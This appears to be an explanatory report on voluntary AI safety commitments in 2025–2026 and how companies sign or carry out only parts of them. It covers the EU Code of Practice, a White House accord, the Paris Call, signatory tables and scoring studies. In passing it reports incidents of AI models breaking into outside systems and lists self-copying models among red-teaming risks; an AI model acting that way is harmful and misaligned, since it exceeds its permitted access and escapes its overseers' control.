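# Partial adherence and cherry-picking in voluntary AI safety commitments

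## Voluntary safety commitments and the ways companies keep only part of them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that build AI systems about how they will test, secure and oversee those systems. A voluntary framework is a set of these commitments that companies can join but are not legally required to. Governments brokered some of these frameworks, and independent experts wrote another. Their subjects range from labelling AI-generated images to checking whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Most frameworks have several parts, and a company can often sign only some of them, sign all of them but carry out only some, or change its mind later, so outsiders can learn little from the fact that a company signed.

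AI governance still relies heavily on these promises. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, found that most initiatives for managing AI risk were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

### Why governments ask and companies agree

Governments use voluntary frameworks partly because laws take a long time to pass. When six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation and President Trump opposed a federal law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap for legislation.

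Uncertainty is another reason for using voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data leaves people exposed. A voluntary framework lets officials try out a practice, such as external audits, before they decide whether to require it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the text of the September accord allows that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law.

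The European Union, by contrast, has tied its voluntary code to a binding law. The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that provides a general-purpose AI model, and the code is one way for a company to show that it has met them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods.

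When no law enforces a framework, companies that sign it gain reputation and possibly face less pressure for regulation. The gain in reputation can be immediate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks declared at once that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, although the accord had no deadlines at that point. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that the signing came amid heavy pressure from lawmakers and the public, after a run of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. Trump responded that AI companies should police themselves. None of this proves that any company signed to hold off a law, but a company that wanted to do so had a reason to sign.

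### The main frameworks by date

- In July 2023 leading AI companies made a set of commitments to the White House which, in the summary on the Longterm Wiki, covered ways to identify AI-generated content, cybersecurity and research on societal risks, with no legal obligation to comply.
- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, AI developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further organisations that joined by February 2025.
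- In July 2025 the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security.
- In August 2026 leading developers agreed to a US framework under which they can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, though Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish the text.
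- On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), which has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board.
- On 3 December 2026 the same six companies agreed on the first deadlines for the Accord, which run from 31 December 2026 to 31 January 2027.
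- On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British organiser of policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles, ten aims for "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting King Charles had convened.

These instruments differ a good deal in how much a company could fail to do. The Dumfries House Principles are among the looser ones. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents them as values people might use to judge their choices, with no intention to prescribe a regulatory system. It names the companies as contributors, whereas LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls several of them signatories. It is hard to tell whether a company has only partly met an aim such as sharing the benefits of AI fairly, because nobody has defined what meeting it in full would involve. The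 Accord is more definite, since an outsider can in principle find out whether a company has hired an auditor.

Here, a module is a part of a framework that a company can sign, carry out or drop separately from the rest. A menu is a framework whose modules companies can sign separately, and a package is one they can sign only as a whole. A core requirement is a part that every participant must accept. A framework can have a few core requirements and make the rest optional.

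Companies can choose which parts of the EU Code to sign, since the Commission has accepted a signature to a single chapter. The Accord is one short document, signed by six chief executives or other senior figures. Its four layers are still modules in the sense used here, because a company that signed the whole document could set up the internal team and never convene the board committee.

### Four points at which parts fall away

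A company can sign some modules of a framework and not others. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code. A partial signature is the easiest kind of gap to notice, because the Commission publishes a list of signatories and mentions xAI's choice directly beneath it.

Companies also leave out parts of a commitment when they write their own frameworks. Many commitments are promises to have a policy, which the company then drafts itself. The main example is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The frameworks describe the tests a company intends to run and the safeguards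 it intends to add as its models become more capable. The company chooses which risks to include, which test results count as dangerous and how it will respond to them. Hypothetically, a company that promised a policy on severe risks might write one that covers cyberattacks and leaves out biological weapons. It would have published a framework as promised, and readers would notice the omission only if they knew what a complete framework should contain.

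The Accord's December deadlines leave similar room. The signatories committed to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place by the end of January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The effect of that commitment depends on how strict those standards turn out to be.

Partial implementation means that a company signs a commitment and carries out only some of it. For instance, a signatory of the Accord could hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and never complete an audit. It would still have met its deadline because, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

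How much of this counts as a breach depends on the wording. According to the White House statement on the December meeting, the companies agreed to hire an auditor, but for board oversight they only "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027. A company that misses that date can still say it aimed to meet it. The weaker wording applies to the only layer of the Accord that would put compliance in front of directors, who have authority over the managers running the controls.

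Finally, a company can revise or withdraw a commitment. Suppose a company keeps its external auditor for a year and then hands the work back to its own staff. An outsider who checked in the first year would have found full compliance. Some commitments also include an escape clause, which lets the company lower or suspend them under stated conditions without revising the text. For example, a company might promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival has already released a comparable one.

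Revisions can also strengthen a commitment. The Accord had no dates in September, but they were added in December, making it easier to tell when a company has fallen behind. Determining whether a change to a framework is backsliding therefore requires comparing the two versions.

The four points can affect the same company in turn. It might sign two of three modules, write a narrow policy under one of them, and then carry out half of that policy. Each step looks modest by itself, and the company's original press release stays the same.

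### When a missing part is not cherry-picking

Cherry-picking means taking on the parts of a commitment that place little burden on a company and leaving out the more burdensome ones. Because the definition depends on burden, a gap in a company's record is not enough to show cherry-picking. A fair assessment also has to rule out two other common explanations.

A company may skip part of a commitment because that part does not apply to it. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code concerns only the small number of providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. A small developer without such a model has no obligations under the chapter yet, so it avoids nothing by not signing and deserves no particular credit for signing. Counting signed chapters would therefore underrate a small developer that skipped this one and overrate one that signed it.

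It isn't always clear, though, whether a commitment applies to a company. The US framework of August 2026 appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On that reading, a company that releases only open-weight models has nothing to submit for government review and isn't neglecting a duty. But Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Companies also have some control over whether the framework applies to them, since they choose whether to release a model openly, and doing so could spare them some regulatory obstacles. An exemption is a weaker excuse when it results from a choice the company made with the rule in mind than when it results from the kind of company it is.

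The other explanation is equivalent means, where the company leaves out part of a commitment and reaches the same aim by a different route. xAI, for example, did not sign the Transparency and Copyright chapters of the EU Code. The European Commission states that xAI will therefore have to show that it complies with the AI Act on those subjects through "alternative adequate means". xAI still has those legal duties, but it gave up a convenient way of proving that it meets them.

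That does not settle whether xAI was cherry-picking. Which commitments are hardest to meet depends on the company. A copyright policy may be a burden for a developer that trains on large amounts of other people's text, while a safety chapter may require little extra work from one that already does most of what is in it. xAI's choice could therefore fit the pattern, even though it accepted the chapter written for the riskiest models and declined the two that apply to every provider. Somebody also has to examine xAI's alternative to determine whether it is a good one, since the existence of a legal duty does not show that it is.

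Under the EU Code, somebody has the authority to do so. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements and came with no enforcement mechanism, so a company that replaced the external auditor with a method it preferred would not have to justify the substitution to anyone. Some frameworks in other fields address this with a "comply or explain" rule, which requires a company to follow a provision or state publicly why it does not. Outsiders can then test the explanation, which can show that the provision does not apply or describe the substitute. A company that can do neither has to give a weaker explanation in public.

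### What people disagree about

Defenders of partial adherence argue that the realistic alternative is usually no promise at all. A company that would refuse a whole package may accept half of it, and regulators, journalists and its own staff can then hold it to that half. It may also accept more later. Critics answer that a company can keep only the easy parts and still get most of the reputational benefit, because the public remembers that it signed and seldom learns what it left out. They add that legislators then feel less urgency about the remaining parts.

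The public argument over the Accord is about voluntary pledges in general, but it divides people in much the same way. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the agreement was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has pressed for slower development of the most capable models, also signed it and called it a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center holds that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks, so on his view even a full pledge would not.

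Much of this dispute depends on additionality, the part of a company's practice that would not have happened without the commitment. If a developer already had an internal safety team before it signed the Accord, keeping its promise to form one adds nothing. Comparing signers with non-signers does not reliably measure additionality, because the two groups may have differed before anyone signed, which researchers call a selection effect. Careful companies may be more willing to sign, and they would then look better than the rest even if the framework had changed nothing. The case for partial adherence requires at least some additionality. Critics can accept that there is some and still object if the credit a company receives is large enough to delay a stronger rule.

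## Finding out what a company has signed

News reports are an unreliable guide to what a company has agreed to. Reporters have used two names for the same White House document and three for one of the companies that signed it. Anyone judging a company's adherence does better to start from official records:

1. Find the organiser's own list of signatories, and note the date of the copy.
2. Identify which modules the company signed. If the text has no separate modules, pick out the sentences that commit the company to do something.
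3. Read the terms of signature, including what a company loses by leaving out a module and how it can withdraw.
4. Check which laws bind the company whether or not it signs.
5. Compare the list and the text with earlier and later versions.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a good case to practise on because it has an official list of signatories, published terms and chapters that companies can sign separately, and it is based on a binding law.

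### The signatory list of the EU Code

In September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories included 21 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI appeared only in a note about the single chapter it signed, and Meta was not listed.

A company missing from the list may still have signed. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about signing that it publishes a signature only if the signatory agrees, and the list carries a warning that new names can take time to appear. Meta's status is clear, however, because it announced that it would not sign.

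A company on the list may not have signed the Safety and Security chapter, which is optional for developers that have no model with systemic risk and don't intend to build one. If such a developer does sign the chapter, the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The list doesn't show whether a company signed the chapter or which models it specified. To find out whether one of the smaller companies has signed, an outsider would have to see its signature form or ask the company.

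### The three chapters and the law beneath them

The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act, and the Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Transparency chapter is mostly about record-keeping. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory fills in a standard form for each model before releasing it in the EU. The form covers how the company trained the model, where the data came from, how much computing power and energy it used, and which uses it approves. The company keeps the form for at least ten years and gives it on request to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. Businesses that build products on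 the model can get the information they need within 14 days. The chapter exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. It encourages companies to publish the documentation but does not require it.

Under the Copyright chapter, a signatory must write a copyright policy and limit how it collects training data from the web. Its crawlers may not bypass paywalls or visit sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. They must also follow machine-readable opt-outs, such as robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that crawlers should not access. The company must take technical steps to stop its models from producing infringing material and give rights holders a contact point for complaints. A company that does all this could still lose a copyright case, since the courts decide what the law requires.

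The Safety and Security chapter asks for much more. A signatory has to write a frontier safety framework, and the Code prescribes a good deal of what goes into it. The company must:

- define tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached;
- explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests;
- estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far;
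- continue developing or releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable;
- send the AI Office a report on the model before release;
- give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced model versions;
- report serious incidents quickly, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

These rules limit what a company can leave out when it drafts its own policy. For example, an appendix to the Code lists risks that every signatory has to identify. The company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to a regulator that sees the unredacted framework.

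The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, whether or not a company has signed the Code. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to models and order recalls. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher. Release dates therefore matter when comparing companies, because a provider with only older models may still have time to comply.

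### Why xAI signed one chapter and Meta signed none

xAI announced its decision on X at the end of July 2025. In the post, as quoted by Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it supports AI safety. It called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as an over-reach. It did not say which transparency requirements it objected to. Reuters asked outside business hours whether xAI planned to sign the other two chapters and got no reply.

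This explanation bears on whether xAI was cherry-picking. xAI called the requirements it declined harmful to innovation, which is close to saying that it finds them burdensome. It may still be right that they do more harm than good. Its complaint was also partly about the AI Act itself, which binds xAI whatever it signs.

Shah reports that Meta gave two main reasons for refusing the whole Code: it creates legal uncertainties for developers, and some of its measures go far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Kroet also quotes Meta as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

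Readers can check the claim about scope by comparing each measure in the Code with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company can therefore rely on the Code, but this does not mean that the Act requires every measure in it. Meta could be right that parts of the Code exceed the law, and it would still have to do everything the law requires of it.

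Google had similar worries but signed anyway. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, wrote that the Act and the Code risked slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI. Dislike of the rules therefore does not fully explain Meta's refusal. Meta may have seen more legal risk in signing than Google did, or cared less about the benefits.

### What opting out costs

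A company that declines a chapter of the Code gives up the easier way of showing compliance only for that chapter. Under the European Commission's terms, xAI can therefore still rely on the Code for safety and security.

A provider that does not follow the Code has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the ones in the Code, which makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. If xAI did this, it would compare its copyright practices with the chapter it called an over-reach. This resembles comply or explain, except that the company explains itself to the regulator and the public may never see the explanation.

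Such a provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission reasons that the AI Office will know less about how the company complies and will need more detail, including about changes the company makes to a model after release. The guidance does not specify how this would work for a company that signed only one chapter. The extra requests would probably depend on which chapter it signed, since the main benefit does.

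Signatories, by contrast, can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code. The Commission recognised that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, would take time. It said it would not necessarily treat a company that had not fully implemented the Code straight after signing as having broken its commitment, but would assume good faith and help the company catch up. An early gap in a signatory's practice is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though the evidence gets stronger the longer the gap lasts.

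The cost of this depends on the company and on how often the AI Office asks questions. A large developer with a legal department might find a gap analysis a minor expense compared with changing how it collects training data. The terms make opting out less convenient but don't guarantee that signing is cheaper.

A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, and the guidance mentions no notice period or penalty. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and, if the text changes, invite signatories to sign the new version. A company could decline and remain a signatory of the old text, so it helps to record which version it signed.

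### What xAI and the Commission have done since

The signatory page does not show what xAI has done under the chapter it signed, how it has handled the two chapters it declined, or whether the Commission has used its enforcement powers since August 2026. That information has to come from xAI's publications and the Commission's enforcement announcements.

The main evidence for the chapter xAI signed would be the company's safety framework and its reports on individual models. xAI must send the AI Office the complete framework, and any later update, within five business days of finalising it. The Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when this is needed to reduce risks. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. Readers can compare any published framework with the list of required contents above. A missing public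 report would not show that xAI had failed to send one to the AI Office.

xAI's record on transparency and copyright is harder for outsiders to check, because its explanation of its alternative measures goes to the AI Office, as would any gap analysis. Outsiders can still check whether xAI has published a copyright policy, how its crawlers treat robots.txt files and whether rights holders have somewhere to complain. Good results would show that xAI takes some of the measures in the Copyright chapter, but not that the AI Office has accepted its overall approach.

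If the Commission announced no penalties, that would be just as hard to interpret. It might have asked xAI for information privately and been satisfied with the answer, or it might not have looked into it yet.

### Why the list went from 26 names to 21

Kroet reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies had signed the Code. The September 2026 list has 21, plus xAI. These counts are not enough to conclude that five companies withdrew.

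It is unclear whether the 26 included xAI. If they did, the comparable figure for 2026 is 22, and the drop is four. New companies can also sign at any time, so the totals show only the net change. If two had joined, for example, a net drop of five would mean that seven had dropped off the list.

A name may have disappeared from the list because the company withdrew its signature, closed, merged with another signatory, or stopped agreeing to publication. The Commission does not give a reason for the change or dates for individual signatures on its page. All seven companies that Kroet named in 2025 (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha) were still on the list in 2026.

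Readers can settle this by comparing the two full lists, identifying the missing names and asking those companies or the AI Office. They can also check who belongs to the taskforce that signatories set up, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Its rules of procedure come with an official list of members. If a company has disappeared from the main list but is still on the taskforce, it probably did not withdraw.

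### Three declarations from late 2026

The same steps give less certain answers for the three declarations that AI companies joined or helped to write between September and December 2026.

The White House Accord is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and some reports, including Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, use that name. Its official record is scattered over social media. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* credits its images of the document to Trump's Truth Social account, and the White House published the December deadlines on X. The reports list the same six signatories, but Elon Musk's company appears as xAI in Duball, SpaceXAI in Tom's Hardware and SpaceX in Stan. A reader who checked the EU list for exact matches could miss that xAI is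 on both lists.

The wording of the Accord's four layers shows what a signatory has agreed to do. Companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure the models do not break into other systems. The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are strict enough, so a company with weak controls that worked as designed could pass.

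Each company agreed to form its internal team and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Outsiders can check whether a company has announced a roadmap, but they may have to take its word that it has formed the team.

France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The call has no chapters to choose between, but its wording is stronger on some points than on others. In the text on Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, and "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management and of reporting lines that protect internal researchers.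 A company that did nothing about the points it only acknowledged or recognized would have a better defence than one that built no shutdown mechanism.

Even the firmer promises are qualified. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with existing practices. A company that already lets outside experts test its models could probably meet this without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The signatories make a stronger commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that the competent national authorities establish or recognise, but its effect depends on what those authorities decide.

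Official copies of the Paris Call list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six states. The Dutch government's page, dated a day later, lists nine companies and nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaving out the AI developer Sakana AI. Neither page has an explanation for the differences, though according to the Canadian one, the declaration was open to new endorsements and updates were under way. The texts also differ slightly. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not.

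A search for an official list of signatories to the Dumfries House Principles finds none. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, along with unnamed others. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), a notice from the estate where the first meeting took place, thanks the people who attended and contributed. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the text was developed with the companies. LaCasse cites the BBC for the list of signatories and says it is unclear how binding the principles are.

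OpenAI's George Osborne said that the company welcomed the Principles, which falls short of a promise to follow them. The Principles are also broad. They include AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", human accountability, prudence in developing the most advanced systems, opportunities in work and education, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Until a company states that it has adopted the Principles, it is safest to say only that it took part in writing them.

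### Which companies are on which list

The table covers Meta and every company that the official sources name in connection with at least one of the 2026 declarations. The EU column uses the Commission's September 2026 list, and the Paris column uses the Dutch list of 10 November. The last column shows the participants named by the Ditchley Foundation.

| Company | EU Code | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
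|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed | Signed | Listed | Participant |
| OpenAI | Listed | Signed | Listed | Participant |
| Google | Listed | Signed | Not listed | Participant (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | Listed | Not a signatory | Listed | Participant |
| Amazon | Listed | Not a signatory | Not listed | Participant |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Signed | Not listed | Not named |
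| Meta | Refused | Signed | Not listed | Not named |
| Nvidia | Not listed | Signed | Not listed | Participant |
| Mistral AI | Listed | Not a signatory | Listed | Not named |
| Black Forest Labs | Listed | Not a signatory | Listed | Not named |
| Cohere | Listed | Not a signatory | Listed | Not named |
| Domyn | Listed | Not a signatory | Listed | Not named |
| Hugging Face | Not listed | Not a signatory | Listed | Not named |
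| Synthesia | Not listed | Not a signatory | Listed | Not named |
| Sakana AI | Not listed | Not a signatory | On the Canadian list only | Not named |

Another twelve companies, including IBM, Aleph Alpha and ServiceNow, are only on the EU list. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies with a positive entry in every column and no entry limited to one chapter.

### Did the less demanding texts attract more companies?

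A vague declaration would seem likely to collect more signatures than a detailed code. The EU Code is clearly the most demanding of the four texts, since it sets out specific measures and a regulator monitors them. The Dumfries House Principles are the least demanding. The Accord and the Paris Call fall in between, and which of the two is more demanding is debatable.

The totals do not follow that order. Twenty-one companies have signed the Code, and xAI has signed part of it. Nine or ten have signed the Paris Call, and six have signed the Accord. The Dumfries House Principles have no signatory count to compare.

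Much of the Code's lead comes from companies that appear nowhere else, and some of them may not have had the chance to join the other texts. It is fairer to compare only the nine best-known companies in the table: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six of them are on the EU list, and xAI signed one chapter. Six signed the Accord, four are on the Paris list, and six are named participants in the Dumfries House process. Again, there is no sign that easier texts attracted more companies.

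The theory fits some companies but not others. As it would predict, Meta refused the Code and signed the much shorter Accord, and xAI accepted one chapter of the Code and all of the Accord. Google, however, accepted the detailed Code but did not sign the looser Paris Call. Amazon is also missing from the Paris Call.

Demanding terms may still affect participation. Unlike the declarations, the Code offers its signatories an easier way to comply with a law that binds them anyway. It has also been open since July 2025, whereas the Accord came out of a single White House meeting and the Paris Call was less than a month old in early December. Some companies had little reason to consider every text. Hugging Face is best known for hosting models that other people have made, and Nvidia for its chips, so a code for model providers may matter less to them than to OpenAI. A proper test would offer the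 same companies a more demanding and a less demanding version of the same text at the same time.

The table also doesn't show why a company did or didn't sign. Meta and xAI explained their decisions on the EU Code, so their stated reasons can be examined. An empty cell elsewhere might mean that a company objected to the text, that nobody invited it, or that its lawyers were still reviewing the text. Stanciuc notes that Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call, but this may not mean they refused. The United Kingdom was also missing from the Canadian list on 9 November, and by the next day the Dutch government was listing it among the signatories.

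## Measuring which commitments are carried out

Most voluntary AI safety commitments are too broad to check directly. To measure whether a company has carried one out, an assessor has to break it into specific questions, look for evidence on each one and combine the answers into a score. The assessor's choices at every step can raise or lower the company's ranking.

### Turning a promise into indicators

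An indicator is a sign, specific enough for outsiders to check, that a company has done part of what it promised. In the 2023 White House commitments, for example, companies promised to reward people who responsibly report weaknesses in AI systems, and to include those systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. An assessor can check whether a company offers bounties, contests or prizes for reports of unsafe behaviour, and whether its general bug bounty programme covers its AI systems.

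Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. To measure whether a company carries out its red-teaming commitment, an evaluator has to ask whether the company's own staff test its models, whether outside experts do, and whether the tests cover all the risks the White House listed, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

The procedure is much the same for any framework:

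1. Copy out the exact wording and mark each separate action in it.
2. Decide which companies each action applies to.
3. Write down what evidence would earn a yes and what would fall short.
4. Set a cut-off date for the evidence.
5. Have two people score every company independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score.
6. Publish the scores with the reasons for them.

It is best to finish the first four steps before looking at any company's record. Otherwise an assessor who finds that a company does badly on a requirement may be tempted to excuse the company from it.

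An indicator for the White House Accord can measure more than the signatories promised. A fair indicator for January 2027 is whether each signatory has hired its external auditor. An assessor can also record whether the auditor has finished an audit, though the companies set no deadline for that. Publishing the auditor's report would be good practice and can be recorded too, but the reported terms do not cover it. Only hiring the auditor should count towards the score for keeping the promise.

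Assessors also need answers other than "yes" and "no". They need "unknown" when the company has published nothing either way, and "not applicable" when the promise does not concern the company. Published scores often count "unknown" as "no" and "not applicable" as "yes", and both practices distort the results discussed below.

Companies' own accounts are a starting point for evidence but can be too generous. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme towards the White House promise on outside reporting without saying that the programme covered its AI systems, and researchers who checked the claim gave it no point. Meta counted its public releases of information about its models as information sharing, although it had made a separate promise to report such information publicly. The researchers did not count these releases, but Meta earned points for information sharing on other grounds.

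### How 16 companies carried out the White House commitments

Those researchers produced the most detailed scoring of any voluntary AI framework so far. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies that had joined by July 2024. Each company received one point or zero on each indicator, based only on public evidence. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship model as of the end of 2024.

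Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. About half the combinations received a point in the final scoring, so two people guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

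The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points out of 30. Apple joined only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence, while every other company had more than 15.

The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. That gap may have existed before any of them signed.

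Scores varied even more between commitments than between the two groups of companies:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Third-party reporting of weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
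| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

A commitment's average score can hide a large difference between its indicators. Under information sharing, all 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements letting the institute test their models directly, got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Information sharing would have scored 100% if forum membership had been the only indicator.

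These results describe the companies as of the end of 2024. The companies have replaced their flagship models since then, and some may have published evidence that would earn them more points, so it would be wrong to quote Apple's 13% as its current score.

### Points for promises that do not apply

Provenance has the highest score in the table, but the figure is inflated because the researchers automatically gave full marks to companies the commitment didn't apply to. The commitment covers ways of marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can tell where they came from. Eight of the 16 companies did not build models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the highest score for any commitment.

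The automatic points also affect the ranking. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it received four of its 24 points automatically. Without those four indicators, it has 20 points out of 26 (77%), level with Google.

A similar problem explains why the study reports two average scores for the commitment to secure model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

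In the score table, the 16 companies earned 11 of 48 possible points across three indicators, or 22.9%. Three of the 11 points went to Palantir, a data analytics company that received full marks by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier model developer. Without those points, the total is eight out of 48, or about 17%.

The same change explains why the text and the table disagree on how many companies scored zero. According to the text, 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks, but in the table ten scored zero and Palantir scored 100%. The text seems to describe an earlier version of the scores in which Palantir had no points.

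If the commitment does not apply to Palantir, neither version is right. Leaving Palantir out gives eight points out of 45, or 18%, with ten of the other 15 companies scoring zero. This is the best figure to use, though it barely affects the finding that companies disclosed very little about how they protect their weights. The effect on Palantir's overall score is much larger. It falls from 47% in the table to 30% without the seven indicators on weight security and content marking, which do not apply to the company.

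Across all the companies, removing the automatic points lowers the share of indicators satisfied from 53% to about 50%.

### Newer scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

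These grades do not update the White House scores, because the index also covers subjects outside those commitments, such as military use of AI and plans for controlling systems more capable than people. It also leaves out most of the 16 companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. The four companies in both assessments rank in the same order, except that Anthropic and OpenAI change places.

Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company letter grades by area, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades. It set no fixed weights for the indicators, so each expert could decide which mattered most and mark a company down when its conduct undermined a policy that looked good on paper. But outsiders cannot trace a grade back to particular indicators, as they can with the White House scores.

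The index's Information Sharing area also needs close scrutiny when the index is used to judge whether companies keep their promises. Five of its ten indicators record whether a company took part in something voluntary, such as signing the EU Code, endorsing a statement on superintelligence or answering the institute's own survey. A company can therefore improve its grade by signing a commitment it has not yet carried out.

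The Future of Life Institute's survey gathered information that companies had not published, but only five of the nine companies replied. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify individual companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

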